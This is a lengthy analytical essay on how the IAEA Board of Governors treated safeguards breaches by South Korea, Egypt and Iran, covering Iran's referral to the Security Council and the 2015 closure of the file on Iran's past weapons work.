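| Uranium hexafluoride | None reported | None reported | 1,005 kg imported, 1.9 kg used in centrifuge tests |
| Uranium tetrafluoride | Converted to metal, amount not given | 67 kg imported | 402 kg imported, 377 kg converted to metal |
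| Uranium dioxide | 0.7 kg used in chemical enrichment | Small amounts made | 401.5 kg imported, about 47 kg used |
| Uranium metal | 154 kg made | 3 kg imported or made | 50 kg imported, 30 kg used in laser tests |
| Thorium compounds | None reported | 9.5 kg imported | None reported |
| Enrichment achieved | Up to 77%, about 10% on average | None | Up to 1.2% with centrifuges |
| Plutonium work | Dissolved fuel that had held about 0.7 g | Dissolved irradiated uranium, separated no plutonium | Separated a small amount |

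Goldschmidt made a similar comparison, but gave 1.6 kilograms for the centrifuge tests and wrote that Iran had used about 400 kilograms of uranium dioxide in experiments. According to the IAEA's figures, Iran imported that much but used only about an eighth of it.

Iran had more undeclared material than South Korea or Egypt, but the gap between Iran and South Korea was smaller than their later histories suggest. Iran's 377 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride contained about 285 kilograms of uranium. South Korea had made more than half as much uranium metal as Iran could have made from that material, and had enriched uranium to a much higher level than Iran had. ElBaradei described the amounts in most of Iran's breaches as "limited" and those in South Korea as not "significant". In both reports he based his concern on the kind of work involved, because enrichment and plutonium separation are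 the two routes to a bomb.

The biggest difference, which the table leaves out, is that Iran was building plants to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. By 2003 it had installed more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant at Natanz and planned to install over 50,000 in a commercial plant beside it. South Korea had dismantled its experimental equipment, and Egypt had no enrichment plant.

### "Breaches" and "failures"

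ElBaradei accused Iran and Libya of a "breach", but not South Korea or Egypt. He called South Korea's failures to report "a matter of serious concern" and described Egypt's "repeated failures" as "a matter of concern".

The detailed charges against Iran and South Korea differ less than these labels do. In both reports, most of the charges are failures to report material or to supply design information. ElBaradei also charged Iran, but not South Korea, with failing to cooperate "through concealment". Yet his report on South Korea records the refused visits, the false statements about lasers and the incorrect entry for the irradiated fuel.

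One defense of ElBaradei's wording is that it hardened as evidence of deception grew. His first written report on Iran, in June 2003, described failures to meet its obligations, and the Board responded with conclusions but no resolution. By that standard, his wording on Egypt was probably appropriate. His wording on South Korea should have been stronger, because he had documented deception there as well.

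### A chairman's conclusion instead of a finding

On 26 November 2004 the Board agreed on a conclusion about South Korea, which its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, issued. In the text, published by the IAEA (2004), the Board shared ElBaradei's "serious concern" about South Korea's failure to report its activities. It also noted the small quantities, welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and asked for further reports "as appropriate". The text does not use the word "noncompliance" or cite Article XII.C. The Board closed its discussion of Egypt in the same way the following year, but did not ask for the report on Egypt to be made public.

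A chairman's conclusion suits governments that want to express concern without punishing a friendly state, because nobody has to vote. It also leaves the legal position unclear, because the Board's failure to report South Korea could suggest, on Goldschmidt's reading of the Statute, that such breaches are not noncompliance.

However, a chairman's statement can contain a finding, as one on Romania did in 1992. Romania's new government had discovered that Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime had separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 without declaring it. Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Board that a state had to observe its agreement even when the quantities were small. The next day the chair, speaking for the Board, referred to Romania's noncompliance, expressed satisfaction that Romania had corrected it, and asked Blix to report it to the Security Council "for information purposes".

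Libya's case was a more recent model. In March 2004, eight months before the Board considered South Korea, it found Libya in noncompliance for a secret programme that included documents on how to build a nuclear weapon. According to the IAEA (2004), the Board used the same paragraph of the resolution to commend Libya for its efforts to put things right and to ask for a report to the Security Council for information only. In response, the Council welcomed Libya's cooperation.

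One objection to using these precedents is that both governments accepted the findings against them, and ElBaradei thought Romania's new leaders wanted theirs in order to discredit Ceaușescu. Another, as Findlay points out, is that the Board cannot dictate what the Security Council does with a report, however the Board labels it.

Neither objection is strong in South Korea's case. Its main ally could veto any sanctions, and South Korea's fear, according to Findlay, was of being equated with North Korea and Iran. A finding also does not require the state's consent. Blix faulted Romania for not reporting its plutonium work, and South Korea had not reported its own. The Board could therefore have recorded South Korea's noncompliance and praised its cooperation in one short statement.

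### The reasons given for leniency

South Korea's cooperation was the best reason for treating it leniently. The country gave inspectors records, samples and access to its scientists, let them seal the equipment, and later dismissed staff and set up a new oversight body. In its safeguards report for 2007, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use, which supports the Board's judgement that South Korea was not hiding a larger programme. But a state that cooperates is remedying a breach that still occurred, and the Board had found Libya in noncompliance despite its cooperation.

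South Korea also said that its government had neither known of the experiments nor authorised them. According to the IAEA, South Korea stated that the institute's president had authorised the laser work, which involved some 14 scientists. Even if no minister knew, the safeguards agreement binds the state, which has to know what its laboratories do with uranium. The government's claimed ignorance affects how much blame it deserved, but has much less bearing on whether South Korea had complied.

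The lack of any known military link in South Korea and Egypt seems more important, but inspectors had not established one in Iran by November 2003 either. ElBaradei reported that month that there was "no evidence" that Iran's undeclared work was related to a weapons programme, though he added that it would take time to conclude that the programme was peaceful, given how much Iran had concealed.

Two further reasons applied mainly to Egypt: that the work was old and that Egyptian scientists had published some of it. Some of the work dated back as far as 40 years, but the irradiation experiments continued until 2003. Goldschmidt objects that if publication were a defence, any state could excuse a secret experiment by publishing something about it. He is right that a journal article does not replace a declaration. But scientists who publish their results are probably not trying to hide them,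 so publication is fair evidence of Egypt's intentions.

### The political reasons

South Korea lobbied hard in Washington, where officials disagreed about what to do. Findlay reports that the State Department's Korea desk wanted to spare an ally. John Bolton, then the department's senior arms control official, suggested that a report to the Security Council could show that South Korea was not seeking weapons. Others suspected that he wanted a precedent to use against Iran. In November the American ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting.

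Porter cites a *Washington Post* story that South Korean officials had urged ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report and threatened to undermine his bid for re-election. If so, they failed, because he reported the 77 per cent figure. Porter also argues that Washington lost interest in a South Korean precedent once Britain, France and Germany reached an agreement with Iran in mid-November that ruled out an early report on Iran. Secretary of State Colin Powell then told the South Koreans that the United States would accept their explanation.

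The sequence fits Porter's theory but does not prove what American officials were thinking. His broader claim, that South Korea had done everything Iran had done, is wrong because South Korea had built nothing like Natanz. He also understates Iran's laser work, counting 8 kilograms of uranium metal when the IAEA's total was 30.

Goldschmidt points to the Six-Party Talks on ending North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. South Korea was taking part, and a report to the Security Council would have been embarrassing. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* notes that the two Koreas had also promised each other in 1992 not to acquire plutonium or enrichment facilities. South Korea's laser experiments were therefore awkward even apart from safeguards.

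The Board had created the other political obstacle itself by not yet finding Iran in noncompliance. A finding against South Korea first would have looked absurd, so leniency towards Iran became a reason for leniency towards South Korea. Goldschmidt thinks the South Korean precedent then probably helped Egypt, along with the Board's wish not to group Egypt with Iran. These considerations have no bearing on whether either state had broken its agreement, though they may have been good diplomacy.

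### What the Board was not told about Egypt

ElBaradei never sent the Board another special report on Egypt, although Egypt found more unreported material, including depleted uranium, when it searched its nuclear sites after October 2006. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from the Inshas research centre. Egypt thought the particles might have come from contaminated transport containers. Goldschmidt complains that the IAEA left the 2007 particles out of its safeguards report for 2007. The IAEA reported them a year later, in a single page on Egypt that described the issues from 2005 as "no longer outstanding".

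In 2003 ElBaradei had called for an urgent investigation of similar particles in Iran. It was reasonable to treat Iran more urgently because it had centrifuges and Egypt did not, but this cannot explain the delay in telling the Board. Findlay recounts that when an IAEA official mentioned the Egyptian particles at a conference, Egypt's ambassador accused the agency of incompetence or ill intent. ElBaradei threatened to send the Board a detailed account of Egypt's own incompetence. Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days, and the Board did not get the account.

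A finding of noncompliance would probably have made such gaps less likely. After the Board found Libya in noncompliance, it received further special reports until it adopted a closing resolution in 2008. South Korea had an Additional Protocol in force, so inspectors could resolve their questions without a finding. Egypt had no such protocol, and Heinonen wrote in 2010 that the question of the particles was still unresolved.

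### Which differences justify different treatment

Iran's industrial plans and its long record of deception were good reasons to treat it more severely. According to NTI, ElBaradei told the Board in November 2003 that Iran had made "a deliberate counter effort, that spanned many years" to conceal its work. Iranian officials had blamed leaking valves for hexafluoride missing from its containers, which Iran had used to test centrifuges. They told inspectors they had scrapped those centrifuges, which later turned up in storage elsewhere in Tehran. This deception justified investigating Iran more closely and pressing it to stop enrichment. South Korea and Egypt had given the Board less reason to do either.

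The Board should have found South Korea in noncompliance and reported the case for information only. South Korea's work may well have been peaceful, but the country had recorded dissolved reactor fuel as unirradiated and denied using uranium in its laser programme, and these are hard to explain as mistakes.

Egypt's case is less clear-cut. Under Goldschmidt's test, Egypt's repeated failures to declare nuclear material would be enough for a finding of noncompliance. Carlson's test would allow the Board not to make that finding, because Egypt's experiments were small and the evidence pointed more to neglect than to deceit.

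The Board did not single Iran out from the start. It did not find Iran in noncompliance in November 2003 either, although ElBaradei's report was already damning. Goldschmidt says the Board did not refer the case to the Security Council then mainly because Iran had just agreed to sign an Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment. In the summer of 2004, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to resume some of the suspended work.

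## Iran 2002 to 2006: from disclosure to the Security Council

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The Board did not find Iran in noncompliance until September 2005, relying on a report it had received 22 months earlier. It then waited more than four months to report Iran to the Security Council. These gaps suggest that bargaining influenced the timing more than evidence did.

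### What inspectors established in 2003

Several governments had briefed the IAEA on possible secret work in Iran since the early 1990s. Findlay thinks the agency could act in 2002 because the new allegations were specific and public. ElBaradei raised them with Iran's atomic energy chief that September and obtained an invitation to visit in October, but Iran put off the visit until February 2003.

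Iran then confirmed that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant and that Arak was a plant for making heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. Building them in secret was not clearly a breach. Iran had not yet accepted modified Code 3.1, so it argued that it could wait to declare Natanz until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, and a heavy water plant contains no nuclear material. Most of the breaches involved older laboratory work, much of which inspectors uncovered by disproving what Iran had told them.

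Iran said it had designed a large uranium conversion plant at Isfahan from a foreign supplier's drawings, without testing the most difficult chemical steps. IAEA experts doubted this, because engineers normally test each process on a small scale first. In July 2003, analysis of waste samples revealed depleted uranium tetrafluoride, a compound Iran had said it never made. Iran admitted to some laboratory experiments in August, and in October it admitted that between 1981 and 1993 it had made practically all the important materials in the conversion process, in kilogram quantities.

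In 1998 Iran told the IAEA that it had lost about 13 kilograms of uranium dioxide during fuel research. Its scientists had in fact used about 7 kilograms of it for these experiments. They made it into targets, irradiated them in a research reactor in Tehran, and then separated a small amount of plutonium from 3 kilograms of the targets.

Iran at first denied testing centrifuges with nuclear material. In August 2003 inspectors took samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, and found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Iran attributed the particles to contaminated imported parts, but in October it admitted testing centrifuges there with uranium in 1999 and 2002.

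Iran made the October admissions under a deadline, so the threat of a Board finding helped produce the evidence for it. On 12 September the Board had declared it "essential and urgent" that Iran correct its failures by the end of October, and had asked ElBaradei for a report that would let the Board draw "definitive conclusions".

In that report, dated 10 November 2003, ElBaradei described a centrifuge programme going back 18 years, a laser enrichment programme going back 12, and a policy of concealment that had "continued until last month". PBS (2003) reported that Iran called the violations trivial and said decades of sanctions had forced it to hide some of its work. Sanctions might explain why Iran hid its suppliers, but not why it reported uranium as lost when it had used it.

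### Why the Board made no finding in 2003

By the time ElBaradei reported, Britain, France and Germany had made a deal with Iran. Their foreign ministers went to Tehran on 21 October, and Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and reprocessing voluntarily, sign an Additional Protocol and cooperate fully with the IAEA. In return, the ministers said that keeping these promises "should enable the immediate situation to be resolved by the IAEA Board". Goldschmidt writes that people understood this to mean the three countries would not seek a report to the Security Council in November.

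The Board's resolution of 26 November noted "with the gravest concern" that Iran had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared facilities, and it "strongly deplored" Iran's breaches. But the resolution contained no finding of noncompliance, and it welcomed the Tehran deal. The Board added that if "any further serious Iranian failures" came to light, it would meet immediately to consider all its options.

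The US invasion of Iraq in March 2003 made many governments wary of going further against Iran. John Bolton wanted the State Department to move Iran's case to the Security Council quickly. He wrote in his memoirs that even if the Council did little, "at least we could check the IAEA/UN box" and then do whatever was necessary to stop Iran getting a bomb. Governments that feared a second war therefore had good reason to vote cautiously. In September, ElBaradei had urged the Board to "exhaust all means at our disposal" before considering alternatives to verification (IAEA 2003). He also feared that Iran would follow North Korea out of the NPT.

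These were sensible reasons to delay a report to the Security Council but weaker reasons to withhold a finding of noncompliance, because the Board could have made the finding and left the report for later, as it did in 2005. However, the United States was pressing for a finding because it expected a report to follow, so other governments could not be confident that they could make the finding and still delay the report.

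The Board soon had reason to act on its warning when, in February 2004, ElBaradei reported that Iran had omitted details of its centrifuge research from its supposedly full disclosure. He called this "a matter of serious concern". Findlay recounts that Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States wanted strong condemnation, while the E3 preferred milder language. Both the United States and Iran privately asked ElBaradei for help with the wording. In March the Board agreed by consensus on a resolution that again did not find Iran in noncompliance, although it found Libya in noncompliance the same month.

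### Dropping the word "non-compliance"

The Secretariat decided during this dispute to stop writing "non-compliance" in its reports. According to Findlay, Rockwood, the former IAEA legal adviser, says the Secretariat had used the term for Iraq, Romania and North Korea because the Board generally agreed that noncompliance had occurred and that the Security Council should know. The Board had reached no such agreement on Iran. The United States pressed ElBaradei to use the word, and Heinonen says that certain other governments pressed him to leave it out.

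ElBaradei chose "breach", which his legal office considered equivalent. He said he did not want to prejudge the Board's decision. He also insisted that "breach" was the tougher word, which Findlay finds implausible. People sympathetic to ElBaradei say his real aim was to give diplomacy more time and to avoid hasty Security Council action or a military attack.

Australia's delegation objected at the time that the Secretariat had let political judgements influence a recommendation that should have been technical. An international commission on disarmament made the same criticism in 2009. The Statute partly supports this view, since it requires inspectors to report "any non-compliance" and does not reserve the term for the Board. The omission also gave Iran the legal objection described earlier.

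Findlay's defence, that the judgement belongs to the governments on the Board, was especially strong here because some of them wanted to use the word "noncompliance" to trigger an automatic report to the Security Council. ElBaradei took the same position after the September 2005 vote. When an Iranian broadcaster asked him whether he had ever reported noncompliance, he answered that he had reported a breach and that it was for the Board to judge whether this was noncompliance (IAEA, *Transcript of the Director General´s Press Statement on Iran*, 2005).

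The practice is a reasonable general rule, but adopting it during a dispute could not be neutral. ElBaradei worried that the Board would follow his wording, and in November 2003 it did, repeating his "failures" and "breaches". His choice therefore helped those who wanted to wait, just as the other choice would have helped the United States. But it probably did not cause the delay, since the Board still made a finding against Libya when he used the same wording.

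### The Paris Agreement and its collapse

The Tehran deal broke down in the summer of 2004. In June the Board deplored Iran's lack of full cooperation, and Iran responded by resuming the manufacture and testing of centrifuges. That November the E3 negotiated a replacement, the Paris Agreement. Iran suspended all enrichment-related work, this time carefully defined, while the two sides discussed a long-term settlement. According to Findlay, Iran agreed on the condition that the E3 not support a report to the Security Council. The Board welcomed the agreement and again postponed a finding. ElBaradei sent the Board no written report on Iran in the first half of 2005, apparently to give the talks a chance.

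Iran elected Mahmoud Ahmadinejad president in June 2005, and on 1 August it decided to restart the conversion plant at Isfahan. According to BASIC (2018), a security research group, the E3 immediately backed the American effort to take the case to the Security Council. On 11 August the Board urged Iran to suspend the work again. A senior Iranian nuclear official, Mohammad Saeedi, said Iran was "not obligated to implement" the resolution, PBS (2005) reported.

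Saeedi had a point about the suspension. The Board itself described it as a "voluntary, non legally binding confidence building measure", and Iran's safeguards agreement allowed it to convert uranium under inspection. Restarting Isfahan was therefore not a breach of safeguards, but it broke a political bargain with the E3 and removed their reason for shielding Iran from a finding.

### How the sponsors softened the September 2005 resolution

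Under the E3's first draft that September, the Board would have reported Iran to the Security Council immediately. RFE/RL (2005) reported that the EU had accepted American calls for tougher action after the talks broke down, but then met intense opposition from Russia, China and others. VOA reported that at least a dozen Board members opposed an immediate report. On 22 September the Europeans circulated a new draft that kept the noncompliance finding but dropped the immediate report.

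The Europeans retreated because Russia and China could veto any action in the Security Council, not because they lacked votes on the Board. EU diplomats said that the original draft had at least a simple majority, and that they would put it to a vote if Russia and China opposed the softer one, according to China Daily's *EU backs down on Iran under pressure* (2005). A Western diplomat told Asharq Al-Awsat that "the Russians are the reason" for the retreat, and hoped that a delay would bring them on board. The American ambassador, Gregory Schulte, called a report to the Security Council "long overdue" but supported the European effort to build a wider consensus, according to Arab News' *EU Backs Off From Calling Iran Before Security Council*.

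On the day of the vote, Russia sought further changes to remove the requirement that a report eventually follow, but the sponsors refused, according to DW. The Board adopted the resolution on 24 September by 22 votes to one, with Russia and China among the 12 abstaining. Venezuela voted against, and India broke with most of the Non-Aligned Movement to vote in favour.

The text published by the IAEA shows the compromise. The Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches", detailed in the November 2003 report, constituted noncompliance under Article XII.C. It also found that Iran's history of concealment raised questions within the Security Council's competence. But it put off reporting Iran to the Council. In the preamble, the Board noted "good progress" in Iran's correction of the breaches, but also that important questions remained open after two and a half years of investigation.

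Governments could therefore describe the result very differently. Nicholas Burns, a senior American diplomat, called it a significant step in "the international effort to isolate Iran" (Burns, *Remarks to the Press on the IAEA Board of Governors Resolution*, 2005). Russia treated it as a signal for more cooperation between Iran and the IAEA, and said the agency could still settle the matter itself (Iran Watch, *Press Release Regarding Adoption by IAEA Board of Governors of Resolution*, 2005). The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected that Iran had gradually resolved its earlier failures and that ElBaradei had confirmed this. That was an exaggeration, since ElBaradei had reported progress but also said that Iran's full transparency was "overdue".

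### What Russia and China obtained before the report

In November 2005 the Europeans again chose not to press for Iran's referral to the Security Council. American and Western officials told the Arms Control Association that they wanted to give diplomacy a chance, and that even an Iranian refusal to negotiate would help by making Iran look unwilling to compromise. Russia had offered Iran part-ownership of an enrichment plant in Russia, which would have let Iran use enriched uranium without producing it at home.

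On 3 January 2006 Iran announced that it would resume centrifuge research, and it soon removed IAEA seals at Natanz and two other sites. The E3 said the talks had reached an impasse and called for a special Board meeting. At the end of the month they and the United States reached a deal with Russia and China in London. According to Security Council Report (2006), a research organisation that follows the Council, Russia and China would support reporting Iran to the Security Council, which would take no action until it received ElBaradei's next report, due on 6 March. The deal gave Russia more time for its enrichment proposal, and Russia and China ensured that the Council would begin by supporting the IAEA's demands.

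On 4 February the Board voted to report Iran by 27 votes to three, with five abstentions. Russia and China voted in favour, while Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. The wording had become milder as the consequences grew more serious:

| Text | Description of Iran's conduct | Provision on the Security Council | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, November 2003 | "Failures and breaches" | None, but "all options" if more serious failures emerged | None taken |
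| First European draft, September 2005 | Condemnation of Iran | Immediate report | Withdrawn |
| Resolution, September 2005 | Noncompliance under Article XII.C | Report required, timing and content left open | 22 to 1, 12 abstaining |
| Resolution, February 2006 | No mention of "non-compliance" | Report on the steps the Board required of Iran | 27 to 3, 5 abstaining |

Findlay finds it odd that the February resolution neither repeated the word "non-compliance" nor cited the relevant part of the Statute. It asked ElBaradei to tell the Council which steps the Board required of Iran, including a renewed suspension of enrichment, and to send all the IAEA's earlier reports and resolutions. The United Nations' *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006) records that he did so the same day. The September finding thus reached the Council as one of many documents. Iran responded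 by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol.

### From a voluntary suspension to sanctions

In February 2006 an American official told the Arms Control Association that the United States would first seek a Security Council statement urging Iran to cooperate, then a resolution making the IAEA's demands legally binding, and then sanctions. The Council followed that order, though more slowly than the official expected. It issued a statement on 29 March, and on 31 July it adopted Resolution 1696, which demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing within a month or face possible sanctions.

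Iran did not suspend, and in December the Council imposed the first sanctions in Resolution 1737. States had to stop supplying Iran with equipment and technology that could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water work or the development of missiles for nuclear weapons. The Council asked ElBaradei to report within 60 days on whether Iran had suspended this work, and said it would lift the sanctions if Iran complied fully and consider more if it did not, according to the United Nations. Further resolutions followed in 2007, 2008 and 2010, and the Director General was still reporting to the Council under the 2010 resolution in late 2012 (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2012)).

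The Security Council sanctioned Iran mainly for continuing to enrich uranium, which its safeguards agreement permitted under inspection. The sanctions only indirectly penalized the breaches that the Board had found, which were failures to declare nuclear material and facilities. Iran had already corrected many of these breaches. Findlay notes that Resolution 1737 does not use the word "non-compliance" and refers to "compliance" only with the Council's own demands.

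A state that has hidden enrichment for 18 years gives others reasonable grounds to want it to stop enriching while inspectors check the rest of its programme. But how far to trust Iran was a political judgement, which the Board's finding of past breaches could not settle.

### Whether evidence or bargaining set the timing

The September 2005 resolution is the best evidence that bargaining set the date of the finding. The Board based the finding on breaches detailed in ElBaradei's November 2003 report, which contained almost everything it needed. Over the next two years inspectors learned more, but Iran also corrected many of its breaches. The biggest changes were that Iran had restarted conversion and the E3 had stopped protecting it.

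Iran has a stronger complaint here than its argument about the missing word. The Board found it in noncompliance for old breaches, some already corrected, just after it had resumed an activity that its safeguards agreement allowed. The Board probably would not have made the finding that September if Isfahan had stayed shut. To that extent, the E3 and the United States were using the finding as leverage over enrichment.

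But the delay in finding Iran noncompliant had favoured Iran. The Board could have made the finding in November 2003, but the E3 delayed it in exchange for a suspension that Iran then ended. Correcting a breach also does not erase it, as the findings on Romania and Libya show. The finding was therefore sound, though the Board would have done better to make it in 2003 and postpone only the report to the Security Council. It could then have rewarded Iran's cooperation without suggesting that noncompliance depended on whether Iran was negotiating.

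New evidence did emerge between the finding and the report. Iran had shown inspectors a 15-page document on casting and machining uranium metal into hemispheres. On 31 January 2006 Heinonen, by then head of the safeguards department, told the Board that the document was related to making parts for nuclear weapons. This may have made it easier for some governments to vote yes four days later. But on 12 January the E3 had already called for the meeting because Iran was restarting its centrifuge work, and the six powers had made their bargain in London before the Board could consider what Heinonen had told it.

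## December 2015: closing the file on Iran's past weapons work

The 15-page document on uranium hemispheres, which Heinonen described to the Board in January 2006, was one of several signs that Iran had once worked on a nuclear weapon. The IAEA called its questions about this work the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's nuclear programme. In December 2015 the Board closed its consideration of them, although Iran had left several unanswered. Iran's critics complained that the decision was political, as Iran usually does when a case is opened against it.

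### What the IAEA suspected

The IAEA (2011) set out its suspicions under twelve headings in an annex to its November report on Iran. Most of them concerned an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of highly enriched uranium until it can sustain a chain reaction. The explosives must compress the core evenly, so designers need detonators that fire almost simultaneously and a way to spread the detonation over the whole surface. They can test the arrangement with a metal such as tungsten in place of the uranium. They also need a source of neutrons to start the reaction. The IAEA had information about Iranian work in all these areas.

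Much of the information about Iran's past weapons work came from more than a thousand pages of documents that one unnamed government had supplied. The documents described a project called the AMAD Plan, whose engineers had studied how to fit a new spherical payload into the Shahab 3 missile. Other governments told the IAEA that senior Iranian officials had halted the project in late 2003 but that some of the work later resumed.

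In a 117-page reply in 2008, Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries and argued that anyone could have fabricated electronic files. But it confirmed some of the names, places and organisations in them. At a meeting that May, it also agreed that the information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme.

The IAEA judged its information "overall, credible" because details from more than ten governments, its own research and Iran itself were consistent. Intelligence services share material and can repeat one another's mistakes, so agreement among governments is weaker evidence than what the IAEA confirmed for itself. For example, its staff met a foreign explosives expert and established that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. One government said he had spent much of his career in another country's weapons programme. Iran said he was there to help make tiny industrial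 diamonds.

Engineers can test a detonator or model a warhead without nuclear material, so proof of most of the suspected work would not have shown that Iran broke its safeguards agreement. But Iran still had to answer questions about that work, because the Security Council had ordered it in 2010 to cooperate fully on them.

### A promise to close the issue before the answers came

On 14 July 2015, the day Iran and the six powers concluded the JCPOA, Director General Yukiya Amano and Iran's atomic energy chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, signed a timetable for settling the questions. The IAEA's *Road-map for the clarification of past and present outstanding issues* (2015) gave Iran until 15 August to provide written explanations. The IAEA then had a month to send follow-up questions, and the two sides had to finish their meetings and visits by 15 October. Amano had to give the Board a final assessment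 by 15 December. The Road-map did not specify how complete Iran's answers had to be.

In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015), the six powers also promised to submit a Board resolution "with a view to closing the issue" once Amano had reported. The promise was "without prejudice to the competence of the Board", so the other 29 members remained free to refuse. But the six made it five months before they could know what Amano would conclude. The E3 had given Iran a similar assurance in Tehran in 2003.

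The American position had softened by then. In April, Secretary of State John Kerry told PBS News Hour that Iran would have to disclose its past military work, saying "They have to do it." In June he said the United States was "not fixated" on Iran accounting for the past, because "We know what they did", according to Iran Watch's *Secretary Kerry Discusses Resolution of "Possible Military Dimensions" of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2015). He still wanted to know that the work had stopped, and said significant sanctions relief depended on it.

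Iran treated meeting the timetable as the test for closing the file. On 15 October, when the IAEA announced that the two sides had completed their activities, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the agency could now "close the dossier" for good, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Can Close ‘Past, Present Issues’ over Iran’s Nuclear Case Forever* (2015).

### What Amano concluded

Amano reported on 2 December. The table summarises Iran's explanations and his conclusions, as given in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

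| Topic | Iran's position | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Denied any coordinated weapons programme | Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating such work before the end of 2003 |
| Procurement | Asked about a high-speed camera for conventional use but never bought it | None, and no new information |
| Nuclear material | Gave access to a uranium mine | No sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had belatedly declared |
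| Bomb components | Denied metalwork designed for nuclear devices, would not discuss similar work | No activity directly traceable to the document on hemispheres |
| Detonators | Needed them for safety, and later for oil and gas wells | Relevant to a bomb, but with growing civilian and conventional uses |
| Spreading the detonation | Developed the technology for conventional weapons | Relevant to a bomb and a few other uses |
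| Explosive tests at Parchin | Used the building to store chemicals | The evidence did not support Iran's account |
| Computer modelling | Denied modelling a nuclear device | Iran modelled one before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, though incompletely |
| Neutron source | Denied work on the suspected type | None, and one earlier indicator was weaker than first thought |
| Preparing a test | None recorded | No new information |
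| Fitting a missile | Let inspectors visit two workshops | The workshops matched the documents, but there was little else new |
| Fuzing and firing | None recorded | No new information |

Amano concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" as a coordinated effort, and that some activities had taken place later. He judged that the work had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of certain technical skills. He had "no credible indications" that such work took place after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it.

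The statement about 2009 describes what the IAEA knew, and the agency had poor information about those years. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, and the IAEA acknowledged in 2011 that it understood Iran's work after 2003 less well than the earlier work.

Iran had made it almost impossible to reach a firm conclusion about the Parchin military complex. The IAEA suspected that a building there had housed a steel chamber for explosive tests, and asked to see it in February 2012. Satellite images then showed Iran covering the building, replacing part of its roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. When Amano finally went inside in September 2015, he saw no chamber. Samples contained no trace of the chemicals for explosives that Iran said it had stored there, but did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that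 Iran had used nuclear material. Amano could therefore reject Iran's explanation but not prove the IAEA's suspicion. He wrote that Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" verification.

Iran's account of the detonators was also weak. It said it had wanted safer ones to prevent accidents, and in 2014 it listed five accidents. The IAEA found that these had happened in the wrong period and were unrelated to the detonator programme. Iran then listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator.

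The six powers' promise does not seem to have determined these conclusions. Amano contradicted Iran's central denial just as the deal was about to take effect. He also corrected points that had counted against Iran, such as the strength of the evidence on the neutron source. But the process limited how he handled the unresolved questions. Findlay calls the report "extraordinary" because Amano measured progress against a list of agreed steps, some of them the IAEA's own, and did not say that inspectors would keep pursuing those questions.

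### What the Board closed

The six powers submitted their draft on 7 December, five days after the assessment, according to Press TV (2015). The Board adopted it by consensus on 15 December. The adopted text, the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), notes Amano's assessment and the completion of the Road-map on schedule. It "further notes that this closes the Board's consideration of this item", but does not state that Iran had answered the questions.

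The Board also agreed to terminate twelve earlier resolutions once the IAEA verified that Iran had taken the main steps the JCPOA required. They included the September 2005 noncompliance finding and the February 2006 report to the Security Council. Unlike the resolution that ended Syria's case in 2026, the text did not credit Iran with resolving its noncompliance.

The Board easily reached consensus because Iran's accusers and defenders now wanted the same thing. Najafi himself delivered the Non-Aligned Movement's statement at the meeting, according to the South African Government's *International Relations on Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

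Afterwards, President Hassan Rouhani claimed that the IAEA and the Board had admitted Iran "has never deviated from its peaceful path", which was nearly the opposite of what Amano had concluded. Iran's parliamentary speaker, Ali Larijani, said instead that Iran had done some research and had every right to. Both remarks appear in The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran’s Past Nuclear Work* (2015).

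### Whether the Board should have closed it

The main defence of closing the file was that governments knew enough about Iran's past work and had more to gain from monitoring its current activities. In *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Amano (2015) said that the IAEA could not "reconstruct all the details" but had clarified enough to assess the whole picture. American intelligence agencies had concluded in 2007 that Iran halted a weapons programme in 2003, so a confession would mostly have confirmed what Washington already believed.

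The JCPOA, by contrast, contained much that was new. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again, and to let inspectors monitor key centrifuge parts for 20 years and its uranium concentrate for 25.

This defence works better for the United States than for the Board, most of whose members cannot check American intelligence. Inspectors also need to know about past work to decide which people, workshops and equipment to watch. Much of the new access also depended on a deal that the United States left in 2018.

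The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, objected that the investigation "cannot be understood to be concluded". Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, replied that the IAEA had the access it needed (Iran Watch, *State Department Spokesman Mark Toner Comments on IAEA's Iran PMD Report*, 2015), which is hard to reconcile with what Amano wrote about Parchin. Australia's ambassador quoted Amano's words on the obstruction but still supported closing the file (Stuart, *Final assessment on past and present outstanding issues regarding Iran's nuclear program*, 2015).

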